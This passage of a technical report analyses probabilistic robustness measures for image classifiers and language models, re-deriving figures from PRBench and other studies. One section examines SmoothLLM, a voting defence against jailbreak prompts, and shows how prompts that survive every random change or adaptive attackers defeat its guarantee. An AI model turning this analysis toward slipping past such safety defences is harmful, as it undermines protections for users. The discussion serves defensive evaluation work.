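Most of the reversal comes from using different denominators. Robey and colleagues divide by all test images, so an image that the network gets wrong even without noise normally counts as a failure. PRBench divides by the images that the network classifies correctly before perturbation, which removes ordinary errors from the score. Since adversarial training causes more ordinary errors than the other methods, its score rises the most.

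Each study also reports accuracy on unperturbed images, so one kind of figure can be converted to the other. Dividing the 2022 figures by that accuracy gives the share among correctly classified images, and multiplying PRBench's figures by it gives the share among all images. The italicized figures in the table come from these calculations and appear in neither paper.

| Training, CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.01 | Robey and colleagues, all images | The same, correct images only | PRBench, correct images only | The same, all images |
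|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.17% | *83.9%* | 89.82% | *85.2%* |
| Uniform random noise | 79.19% | *84.1%* | 94.90% | *89.4%* |
| CVaR | 88.55% | *94.4%* | 92.56% | *83.2%* |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.32% | *97.6%* | 98.01% | *82.2%* |

PGD training beats CVaR training in both studies when only correctly classified images are counted, so the 2022 experiment already contained PRBench's result. If all images are counted, PGD training is behind CVaR training in both studies. In PRBench it then ranks last, three points below ordinary training, and simple noise training leads by more than four points.

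(The division is approximate, because a network can misclassify a photograph and still get 99% of its noisy copies right. Such images would raise the 2022 figures slightly, so the true shares among correct images are at most the ones shown.)

The choice of denominator doesn't fully explain why the two experiments disagree. In the 2022 experiment, noise training was no better than ordinary training, and CVaR training was much better than both. In PRBench, noise training helped a great deal, and CVaR training did worse than ordinary training when all images are counted. The two CVaR networks clearly differed. PRBench's was only 89.91% accurate on unperturbed images, four points below the 2022 network. It also withstood 33.45% of PGD attacks but none of the attacks by a different method, which suggests that PGD was failing to find adversarial examples that existed. CVaR training has several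 settings to tune, including the training tolerance, and its benefit may depend heavily on them.

### Which images to count

The right denominator depends on the question. A company choosing a network for noisy cameras needs to know how often the network will be right, and users don't care whether noise caused an error, so the denominator should be all images. By that measure, neither study supports using standard adversarial training against random noise within the training radius.

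A count restricted to correctly classified images measures only how much the noise damages predictions that were right to begin with. This helps show why a network fails. If a network is only 84% accurate but 98% of its correct predictions survive the noise, more robustness training is unlikely to help much, while improving its ordinary accuracy could.

This measure has a serious flaw as a way to rank networks, though, because each network is scored on a different set of images, the ones it classifies correctly. The network that labels every photograph "frog" would again score 100%. It would be fairer to compare two networks' stability on the images that both classify correctly.

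The 2022 formula compares every perturbed prediction with the true label, so an image that a network consistently misclassifies lowers its score. The published results fit this. The PGD network scored 82.32%, below its accuracy of 84.38%, which would be very unlikely if stable errors had counted as successes. PRBench nevertheless excludes misclassified images, arguing that a network deserves no credit for being "robustly wrong", and describes their inclusion in the 2022 code as a possible inconsistency.

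PRBench supports adversarial training more strongly at larger radii. The next table shows PRBench's average probabilistic robustness under uniform noise as a share of all images, again calculated by multiplying by accuracy. Both networks were trained at a radius of about 0.03.

| Radius of the test noise | Noise training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | *93.3%* | *83.5%* |
| 0.08 | *85.6%* | *82.1%* |
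| 0.10 | *77.5%* | *81.0%* |
| 0.12 | *66.4%* | *79.5%* |

Noise training gives higher accuracy as long as the noise is no more than two or three times as strong as in training. Beyond that, the adversarially trained network loses accuracy much more slowly and overtakes the noise-trained one. PRBench also varied the type of noise, and adversarial training held up well there too by PRBench's own measure. An engineer who can't predict how strong the noise will be has a good reason to choose adversarial training, despite its lower accuracy under weak noise.

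### Noise training

Wang and colleagues, who introduced average robustness, also proposed the simplest way to train for it. Each time a photograph is used in training, the algorithm adds one random perturbation from r and trains on the result. Over many passes the network trains on many different perturbations, which lowers its average loss under r. According to Zhao, Wang and colleagues showed in theory and in experiments that this greatly improves probabilistic robustness and that the improvement transfers better from training images to new ones.

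A short calculation shows why a low average loss is enough. When a network misclassifies an image, some wrong class has at least as high a probability as the true one, so the true label has a probability of at most one half. Its cross-entropy loss is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. By Markov's inequality,

p(x) ≤ (average loss on random perturbations of x) / 0.69.

An average loss of 0.007 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most about 1% for that image.

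In PRBench, robustness carried over from training images to test images better with noise or CVaR training than with PGD training. The gap in average robustness between training and test images at radius 0.03 was 4.8 points with noise training, 3.9 with CVaR training and 11.4 with PGD training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation from stability theory, which bounds this gap by how sensitive training is to any single example. A small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, which abruptly changes the slope of the worst-case loss. This adds a term that grows with the radius to the bound for worst-case training, but not to the bound for training on an average over random perturbations. Both bounds are upper limits, so they make the measured difference plausible but don't prove that it must occur.

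Noise training also adds almost no computation. In PRBench it took 3 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training images, the same as ordinary training. PGD training took 30 seconds and CVaR training took 61, even though Robey and colleagues had presented CVaR training as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. The comparison depends on how many random copies of each image CVaR training uses and how many steps the PGD attack takes.

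### Looking for the widest region of failures

Noise training leaves a network defenceless against attacks, and PGD training concentrates on single worst points that random noise will almost never hit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, try to combine the two with a method called AT-PR. It trains on adversarial examples but chooses them by the size of the failing region around them. Zhao had set out the problem as a search for

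the δ within ε for which k is largest, where every input within k of x + δ is an adversarial example.

The size of the failing region now matters, rather than the height of the loss. A sharp peak in the loss may contain the single worst perturbation but take up almost no volume, while a broad plateau of milder failures accounts for most of p(x). Correcting the network at the centre of the widest plateau should therefore remove the most failures. Zhao noted that nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network. AT-PR approximates the solution by running PGD from several random starting points, estimating how far the failing region extends around each adversarial example it finds, and training on the example with the largest failing region around it.

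The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 come from PRBench. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks. KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training that PRBench added, searches for the perturbation that changes the network's class probabilities the most, instead of the one with the highest loss.

| Training | Accuracy, no perturbation | ProbAcc(0.01), all images (*arithmetic*) | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
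|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | *89.4%* | 0% | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | *82.2%* | 46.34% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | *85.9%* | 44.77% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | *84.8%* | 44.01% | 160 |

AT-PR improves on PGD training by 2.5 points in accuracy and by about as much in quantile accuracy over all images, but it is slightly less accurate under attack. Among correctly classified images, it has the highest quantile accuracy in PRBench's table, 98.24%, but PGD training is just a quarter of a point behind, so almost all of AT-PR's advantage in quantile accuracy comes from better ordinary accuracy. KL-PGD does slightly better than AT-PR on the first three measures in the table and takes a sixth of the time, so AT-PR's gains probably don't come from looking for wide failing regions.

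Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report a smaller trade-off in generalisation for AT-PR than for standard adversarial training. If they mean the gap between training and test images, PRBench didn't reproduce this result, since the gap in average robustness was 11.7 points for AT-PR and 11.4 for PGD training.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive a training method from two probability distributions over images. The "distance" distribution gives more weight to images close to the original, with density proportional to exp(−c₁·‖x′ − x‖²). The "victim" distribution gives more weight to images on which the network's loss ℓ is high, with density proportional to exp(c₂·ℓ(x′, y)). Adversarial examples are likely under both, so there should be fewer of them when the distributions overlap less. Zhang et al. prove that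 increasing a standard statistical divergence between the distributions, with a correction term, raises a lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

Their appendix shows that the divergence, the correction and the remaining constant in the bound combine into c₂ times the average loss under the distance distribution. The failure probability is therefore at most the average loss on randomly perturbed images, divided by the smallest loss a misclassified image can have. This is the calculation with ln 2 from above, and noise training is the method that follows most directly from it.

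In practice, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir train on adversarial images:

1. Start from an image of pure random noise.
2. Take 100 steps. Each one adds a little noise, then moves the image towards lower values of c₁·‖x′ − x‖² − c₂·ℓ(x′, y), which means closer to the original and towards a higher loss.
3. Do this for every photograph in a batch and compute the network's loss on each resulting image.
4. Weight each loss by exp(−β·ℓ), scaled so that the weights in the batch add up to 1, and adjust the network to lower the weighted total.

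The weights are meant to stop extreme adversarial examples from dominating training. If β equalled c₂ and the batch contained many perturbations of a single image, the weights would exactly cancel the emphasis on high losses, and the method would become noise training again. With one perturbation per image, a β that large would shrink the weights of hard images to almost zero, so β was set to 0.001 and c₂ to 0.42.

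At β = 0.001, the weights have very little effect. An image with a loss of 10, which the network gets badly wrong, has a weight only 1% lower than an image with a loss of 0. The procedure is much closer to an ordinary attack than to random sampling. At the step size of 0.3, sampling correctly from the combined distribution would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 per step, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the method uses 0.001. It is best understood as adversarial training in which the search penalises distance instead of enforcing a fixed radius.

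It does score well on random noise. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the table lists average probabilistic robustness at two noise scales, both well above the usual radius of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy, no perturbation | Robustness at 0.1 | Robustness at 0.2 | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 45.80% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.23% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 44.11% |
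| AT-PR | 80.33% | 95.25% | 78.22% | 40.58% |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.44% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 32.53% |

Clean logit pairing trains on unperturbed images and penalises the network when an attack changes its outputs. The new method leads at both scales, by a fraction of a point at 0.1 and nearly two points at 0.2. Under attack, it scores about 13 points lower than PGD training.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir don't state which images their robustness percentages are taken over, but they are far above the networks' accuracy. One CIFAR-100 network has 92.28% robustness and 49.95% accuracy, which is possible only if misclassified images don't count as failures. If the percentages cover only correctly classified images, multiplying robustness by accuracy puts clean logit pairing slightly ahead of the new method at 0.1, with 79.4% against 78.8%. The new method stays ahead at 0.2, with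 66.5% against 65.6%.

Their test of the weights is less convincing. Removing the weights lowered robustness at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% for a large network on CIFAR-100, and they conclude that the weights are essential. But removing them made no difference for the smaller network on the same data (59.83% without, 59.78% with), and adding the same kind of weights to PGD training helped in some cases and hurt in others. The weights differ by only about 1%, so they seem unlikely to have caused a three-point drop. Chance differences between training runs are a likelier explanation, and the tables don't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

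The comparison also leaves out noise training, which their bound supports most directly and which ranks first in PRBench when all images are counted. The new method took about seven minutes per pass through CIFAR-10 on a single RTX 5090 graphics processor, or nearly 12 hours for the 100 passes they used.

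## Probabilistic guarantees for language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it draws using the model's own probabilities.

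When a language model samples its answers at a temperature above zero, every possible answer has some probability of appearing, unless the program discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Without that filtering, no model can meet a requirement that bad answers never appear. Testers of image classifiers can choose between a worst-case guarantee and a probabilistic one, but usually only the probabilistic one is available for sampled answers.

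Text also has no natural norm. The number of characters that differ between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ, because adding "not" changes a few characters and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every character and preserve it. The perturbation distribution r is therefore usually defined over a set of rewordings that somebody considers harmless, rather than over a radius ε around the prompt.

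The failure probability now involves three random draws:

p = Pr_{x∼D, δ∼r, a∼M(x+δ)}[ H(a) = 1 ].

Here x is a prompt from the input distribution D, x + δ is a reworded version of it, and a is an answer drawn from the model M. The judge H returns 1 if the answer is a failure. Asking again usually helps when failures come from the random draw of the answer, and rephrasing helps when they come from the wording. Neither helps when they come from the prompt itself. No published method bounds the failure probability over prompts, rewordings and answers together for a large model, so each result below holds at least one of the three fixed.

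### Random rewording

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, measured how harmless changes to a prompt affect a model's accuracy. They changed either its layout, such as how the options are numbered, or its text, through typos, markup and invisible characters. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on tasks where the first token is the answer, which removes most of the randomness in the output.

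With layout changes, the Llama model lost an average of 26% of its accuracy, and Qwen and Olmo lost about 17% to 18%. On one multiple-choice task, Llama lost 62%. These averages overstate the problem for tasks in general, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the perturbations lowered accuracy by more than 1%.

In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, random changes mostly cancelled out and the average shift of the score was zero. In the language models, many internal features shifted systematically: their average over perturbed prompts differed from their value on the original prompt. Let C be the largest average shift of one score on any of m prompts. If the perturbation changes n input numbers independently, each by at most c, and the score has steepness at most γ, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the score moves on all m prompts by at most

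C + cγ·√(2n·ln(2m/ρ)).

Making the model less steep shrinks the second term but not C. They therefore estimate the shift with a linear regression on the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and subtract it. The correction needs no labels and adds almost no computation.

Their certificate for a single prompt compares the lead of the correct answer with the shift plus an allowance for random variation. One version uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which a quantity lands t or more from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by t². At a tolerance of ρ = 0.1, the allowance is about 3.16 standard deviations. Suppose perturbations lower the lead by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prompt then needs a lead of 2.58 to be certified, or 1.58 if the shift is removed. The test is conservative, because if the variation were normal, a prompt with a lead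 of 2 would fail only 2.3% of the time, well within the 10% tolerance.

The table shows averages over tasks at ρ = 0.1. The last two columns give 95% confidence lower bounds on accuracy for new perturbed prompts from the same distribution.

| Perturbation and model | Prompts certified, original | Prompts certified, corrected | Guaranteed accuracy, original | Guaranteed accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
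| Layout, Llama 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| Layout, Olmo 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 3.7% | 22.9% |
| Layout, Qwen 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 2.0% | 37.9% |
| Text, Llama 8B | 20.7% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Text, Olmo 7B | 8.8% | 13.5% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Text, Qwen 8B | 32.4% | 63.8% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

The guaranteed accuracies are low partly because the sample is small. The limit is

(1 − ρ) · (share certified − √(ln(2/α)/(2m))),

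which is the earlier bound (1 − ρ)·ProbAcc(ρ) with a deduction for sampling error. Zhou and colleagues held out 15% of 200 examples per task for this step, so m is 30 and the deduction is 25 percentage points. Even a model with all 30 prompts certified would get a guarantee of only 68%.

The theorems are proven, but they assume that the size and spread of the shifts are known. In the experiments, these values were estimated from half of the perturbed copies. The 95% confidence level doesn't account for errors in those estimates, so in practice the certificates are statistical bounds with an additional, unquantified risk. For a single prompt, a tester could get a guarantee without this added risk by running 29 random rewordings. If none fails, p(x) is at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, with no assumptions about the shifts. The correction is still useful for restoring accuracy under text perturbations,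 where it recovered an average of 66% of the accuracy Llama had lost, but it lowered accuracy on unperturbed prompts by 16%.

### Voting over perturbed copies

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas introduced in 2023, adapts randomized smoothing to defend against prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge labels the answers, and SmoothLLM returns one that has the majority label.

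Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacking text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that the attacks' success rate falls gradually and levels off above zero. They replace "always fails" with a probability. If at least k characters of the attacking text change, the attack still works with probability at most τ. (They write ε for this bound, which is the radius in this report.)

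Let h be the probability that at least k of the random changes land in the attacking text. A single copy then gets a harmless answer with probability g, where

g ≥ (1 − τ)·h.

The copies are independent, so the number of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution, and the defence succeeds with probability

Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) of C(N, t) · gᵗ · (1 − g)ᴺ⁻ᵗ.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack, and SmoothLLM changes 24. With k = 6 and τ = 0.05, h is 97.8%, so g is at least 92.9%. Ten copies give a success probability of about 99.998%. They recommend ten copies for a target of 95%, but by the same formula three would give 98.6%.

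The binomial formula is proven, but the guarantee also depends on τ, which is estimated by fitting a curve to measured attack success rates. For one model, attack and type of perturbation, the fitted rate after k character changes is 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which is 4.4% at k = 6 and never drops below 1.3%. A second type of attack was harder to disrupt, and its fitted rate fell more slowly and leveled off at a higher value. The constants have to be fitted again for every combination of model, attack and perturbation type, and they may not carry over to larger models.

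A more basic problem is that the curve averages over many attacking prompts, while the formula requires τ to hold for each one. Voting can't help on an input that fails every time. If 5% of attacking prompts survive every random change and the other 95% survive none, the measured average is still 5%, but voting stops only 95% of the attacks, not the 99.998% the formula gives. Even failure rates measured separately for each prompt would cover only attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

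### One prompt, many possible answers

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt, so only the model's answer is random. They apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to sampled answers to get an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer. They also introduce a lower limit on this probability that holds with certainty.

It relies on the fact that a language model reports the probability of each token, so the probability of any particular answer is a product that a computer can calculate. If a harmful answer begins with a token of probability 0.01 and continues with tokens of probability 0.02 and 0.5, those three tokens together have probability 0.0001. Nobody has to wait for the model to produce them by chance. The algorithm treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, and searches it for harmful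 ones:

1. Start with the empty answer.
2. Pick the unfinished answer with the highest score. The score multiplies the answer's probability by a measure of how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful answers.
3. Extend it with each of the K likeliest next tokens.
4. If the judge flags an extension as harmful, add its probability to the running total and leave that branch. Keep the other extensions for later.
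5. Repeat until half the computing budget is gone, then spend the other half completing the most promising answers with the likeliest token at each step.

The measure of resemblance comes from 64 harmful and 64 harmless sample answers. If this measure is poor, the search finds less, but the total can't exceed the true probability, because each term belongs to a separate set of harmful answers.

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion), with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. In both cases shown here, K was 10 and the prompt asked for the ingredients of an explosive, though the wording differed.

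| Model | Temperature | Proven lower limit | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.264 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |

At temperature 1.0, the limits differ by a factor of about 120,000 for Llama and 10 trillion for Phi-4. Much of this gap arises because so few answers were sampled. The formula returns an upper limit of 0.264 after 12 clean answers and 0.052 after 69. A million clean answers would lower it to about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

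A failure probability measured at one temperature doesn't apply at another, because temperature changes how likely the model is to choose each token. A temperature of 0.2, for example, raises every token's probability to the fifth power before rescaling. If a step has only two options, with probabilities of 1% and 99% at a temperature of 1, the unlikely one drops to about one in ten billion.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That is right if safety means that the probability of a harmful answer is zero. But for Phi-4, the lower limit on that probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is below any tolerance anyone is likely to set, so it doesn't show whether the model is safe enough. Lower limits can only refute a claim of safety, and the evidence for safety here comes from ordinary sampling.

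The same tree could in principle give a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer, by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1, but the probability is spread over too many answers for this to be practical. Even if the most likely token had a 95% chance at every step, the most likely answer of 128 tokens would have a probability of 0.14%. Proving a limit of one in a million would require checking answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99.9999%.

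Another way to study one prompt is to sample harmful answers more often and correct for the oversampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that draws answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights them by their probability under the original model. This takes far fewer samples than drawing from the original model until it fails, but it produces an estimate without proven upper or lower bounds.

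### Rare outputs across many prompts

A company that deploys a model cares how often it will fail across all the prompts it receives. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified form of this problem, with random prompts and temperature 0, so that the model's answer to each prompt is fixed. The model "fails" when its next token is a particular chosen token, which need not be harmful. This definition requires no judge to decide whether an output is a failure, and the true probability can be measured by brute-force sampling.

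They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal digits. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

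Importance sampling, which Mangal and colleagues proposed for pairs of inputs, here draws prompts from a distribution that makes the output token more common. It weights each prompt by its original probability divided by its new one. If the token appears for one in a hundred of the new prompts, and each of those prompts is a million times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸. One version of the method picks each token of the prompt separately, and the other moves from one whole prompt to the next by changing one token at a time.

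Quadratic logit decomposition estimates the probability without looking for such prompts. It records the model's final activations on ordinary prompts, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this makes 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the token. The pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If a large first part only occurs with a small second part, the method still pairs large with large and overestimates the probability.

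Wu and Hilton found that both kinds of importance sampling beat the decomposition, and that all three beat naive sampling. Their error measure depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and it is larger for underestimates. The error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever its search finds nothing. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Someone testing a real model wouldn't have those true probabilities, and so should expect larger errors than the published ones.

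Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark without that adjustment. Their error measure stays finite when an estimate is zero, and it lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced a method that applies multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on images, to the final activations. Its initial samples come from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to those activations.

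The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, the decomposition did best because its estimates were usually too high. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A tester who fears missing a dangerous behaviour might reasonably prefer the decomposition, but estimates that are too high on average are not guaranteed to be too high for a particular token.

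None of these estimates is a bound. The importance-sampling estimates are unbiased in theory but can miss the prompts that produce the token. The other two methods extrapolate from a simplified model of the activations, and their error depends on the tails of the distribution, where there are few samples. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mostly for hexadecimal prompts, to a mismatch between the simplified model and the actual tails. The benchmark's reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

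Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failing prompts, even though these performed worse than importance sampling. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, while training with the activation-based methods might reduce failures that no search has found.

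*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), starts from the probability that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour across repeated answers. According to Parulekar and Liu, it then uses extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size, to predict the risk at the scale of deployment from a much smaller test.

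Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 tested prompts produces an unwanted behaviour once in a million answers, and the riskiest of 10,000 produces it once in 100,000. If the rate keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, a billion prompts should include one that produces the behaviour nearly every time. This forecast is useful because a test of 10,000 prompts would not show such a failure directly. However, it extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. A kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million requests and follows a different pattern would probably not appear in the tested sample, so the forecast would not account for it.

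### When the judge is wrong

Outside experiments with single tokens, someone or something has to decide whether an answer is a failure. A judge can be a list of forbidden words, another language model or a person. Every limit on the failure probability is really a limit on how often the judge flags an answer:

share flagged = p · (share of failures the judge catches) + (1 − p) · (false-alarm rate).

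Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The judge then flags about 0.1% of all answers, a thousand times the true rate of harmful answers, and more than 99.9% of its flags are false alarms. Correcting the estimate would require knowing the false-alarm rate to within about one in a million, which would require labeling about a billion answers reliably.

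False alarms are easier to fix because people can read the flagged answers, which would number about a thousand in a million. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the other 999,000. If a person checks 3,000 of those at random and finds nothing harmful, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most one in a thousand is harmful. If the judge catches half of all failures, an upper limit on flagged answers has to be doubled to cover all failures. If the judge never catches one kind of failure, the limit doesn't cover that kind, however many answers the tester samples.

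The lower limits proven by Nazeri and colleagues can be affected by false alarms. Their framework assumes a correct judge, but several of their experiments used a list of three words as the judge. In one, the prompt asked for software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and the list included Scapy, a general-purpose tool for handling network traffic. One flagged answer warned that hacking is illegal, then named Scapy among packages for "network-related tasks". The proof therefore gives a lower limit on how often the listed words appear, not on how often answers are harmful.

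The proof also requires that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. A word list satisfies this requirement, but a judge that assesses meaning may not. For example, an answer might open with the steps of a scam and then explain how to recognise it. If the judge flags the opening but would have cleared the whole answer, the algorithm counts harmless answers towards the probability of harm, and its "lower limit" can exceed the true value.

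Wu and Hilton suggest defining a vague failure, such as "the model writes buggy code", by giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and counting a failure if the reply ends in "YES". This makes the probability well defined, but it is now the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, not that the code has one. The difference matters most for methods that search for flagged answers, because they find the judge's mistakes along with the model's. If real failures have a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, even a perfect estimate of the probability of a flagged answer would be about ten thousand times the probability of a real failure.

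## When the assumed distribution is wrong, or an attacker chooses the input

A failure probability depends on both the network and the perturbation distribution r, which the tester chooses. If perturbations from the camera, the weather or an attacker follow a different distribution, the stated probability can be far from the actual failure rate even though the tester computed it correctly.

### One network, three kinds of noise

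In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise, Gaussian noise and Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The table gives the average share of correct predictions that stayed correct under noise at a radius of 0.1.

| Training | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.7% | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 82.3% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
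| Adversarial (PGD) | 96.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% |

A tester who assumed uniform noise would expect the ordinary network to lose 38% of its correct predictions, but under Gaussian noise it loses 56%. Noise training also depends on guessing the noise correctly. Under Gaussian noise, the network trained on uniform noise keeps 67.4% of its correct predictions, while one trained on Gaussian noise keeps 83.4%.

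Although the adversarially trained network's three figures are within 2.3 points of each other, which makes the type of noise seem almost irrelevant, its failure rate rises from 3.4% to 5.5% when the noise changes from uniform to Gaussian. This is an increase by a factor of 1.6, slightly more than the ordinary network's 1.5. An engineer who relied on the uniform test to promise a failure rate of at most 4% would break that promise with either network if the noise were Gaussian.

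The difference seems to come mostly from the strength of the noise rather than its shape. Gaussian noise at a radius of 0.08 did nearly the same damage as uniform noise at 0.10 to all three networks (61.9% against 61.7% for the ordinary one, 82.5% against 82.3% for the noise-trained one, and 96.7% against 96.6% for the adversarially trained one). We would expect this if the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation equal to the radius ε and were clipped at that radius. Its standard deviation after clipping would be 0.72ε, compared with 0.58ε for uniform noise, making it about 25% stronger at the same nominal radius.

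The linear classifier behaves the same way, because the shift in its score is close to normal under all three kinds of noise and only the standard deviation matters. This helps engineers whose noise is independent from pixel to pixel, since they can measure its strength, but not those whose noise moves neighbouring pixels together.

### How much a wrong distribution can change the answer

Let r be the distribution the tester assumed and r′ the one that the system actually meets. Suppose the density of r′ is nowhere more than c times the density of r. Adding up the probability of all failing perturbations then gives

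p(x) under r′ = ∫ r′(δ) dδ ≤ c · ∫ r(δ) dδ = c · p(x) under r,

where both integrals run over the perturbations that cause a failure. The failure probability can grow at most c-fold.

For example, a tester assumes that a camera tilts by a uniformly random angle between −10 and 10 degrees, and shows that the failure probability is at most 0.0001. In use, small tilts are more common, and the true density falls linearly from a peak at 0 degrees to zero at 10 degrees on either side. Its peak is twice the uniform density, so c = 2 and the failure probability is at most 0.0002. If the camera sometimes tilts by 12 degrees, no finite c works, because the assumed density is zero there. The tester then has to add the probability of tilts beyond 10 degrees to the bound.

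The bound works well for one angle but badly for whole images, because the density ratios of the individual numbers multiply. If each of 3,072 independent numbers has a density up to 1.1 times the assumed one, c is 1.1³⁰⁷², or about 10¹²⁷. The failure probability probably won't grow that much, but the bound doesn't exclude it.

A tester can avoid this by mixing several kinds of noise, for example by picking uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise with equal probability for each sample. Each kind then has a density at most three times that of the mixture, however many pixels the image has. If the prediction changes with probability at most 0.0001 under the mixture, it changes with probability at most 0.0003 under each kind of noise, and under any other blend of the three. To lower the 0.0003 limit to 0.0001, the tester needs about three times as many samples. The guarantee covers only the kinds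 of noise in the mixture, at the strengths tested.

### The least favourable distribution

Another approach is to name a whole family P of distributions and report the worst one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, argue that testers rarely know r and that the usual uniform and Gaussian choices are only illustrations. Their measure is one minus

the largest value, over all r in P, of Pr_{δ∼r}[F(x + δ) ≠ y],

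averaged over inputs.

The measure now depends on how large P is. If P contains every distribution on the ball of radius ε, the measure becomes worst-case robustness. When x has an adversarial example δ\*, P includes the distribution that always returns δ\*, and the failure probability under it is 1. When x has no adversarial example, the failure probability is 0 under every distribution in P. The measure averaged over inputs is therefore exactly the share of inputs without an adversarial example. Excluding distributions that always return a single point changes little, because a smooth distribution can fit inside the small region of failures around an adversarial example (ties aside).

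The density-ratio bound gives a family of intermediate size. Let P contain every distribution whose density is at most c times r. The least favourable member puts c times the usual density on every failing perturbation, so the worst failure probability is

min(1, c·p(x)).

With c = 1/ρ, this is the formula for CVaR defined earlier. CVaR at a tolerance of 0.01 is therefore the worst-case failure probability when the tester may have underestimated the density of some perturbations by up to a hundredfold. The formula gives p(x) at c = 1, and its value approaches 1 as c grows for every input with a positive failure probability.

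Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't use a density ratio. They search for a bad distribution with gradient descent:

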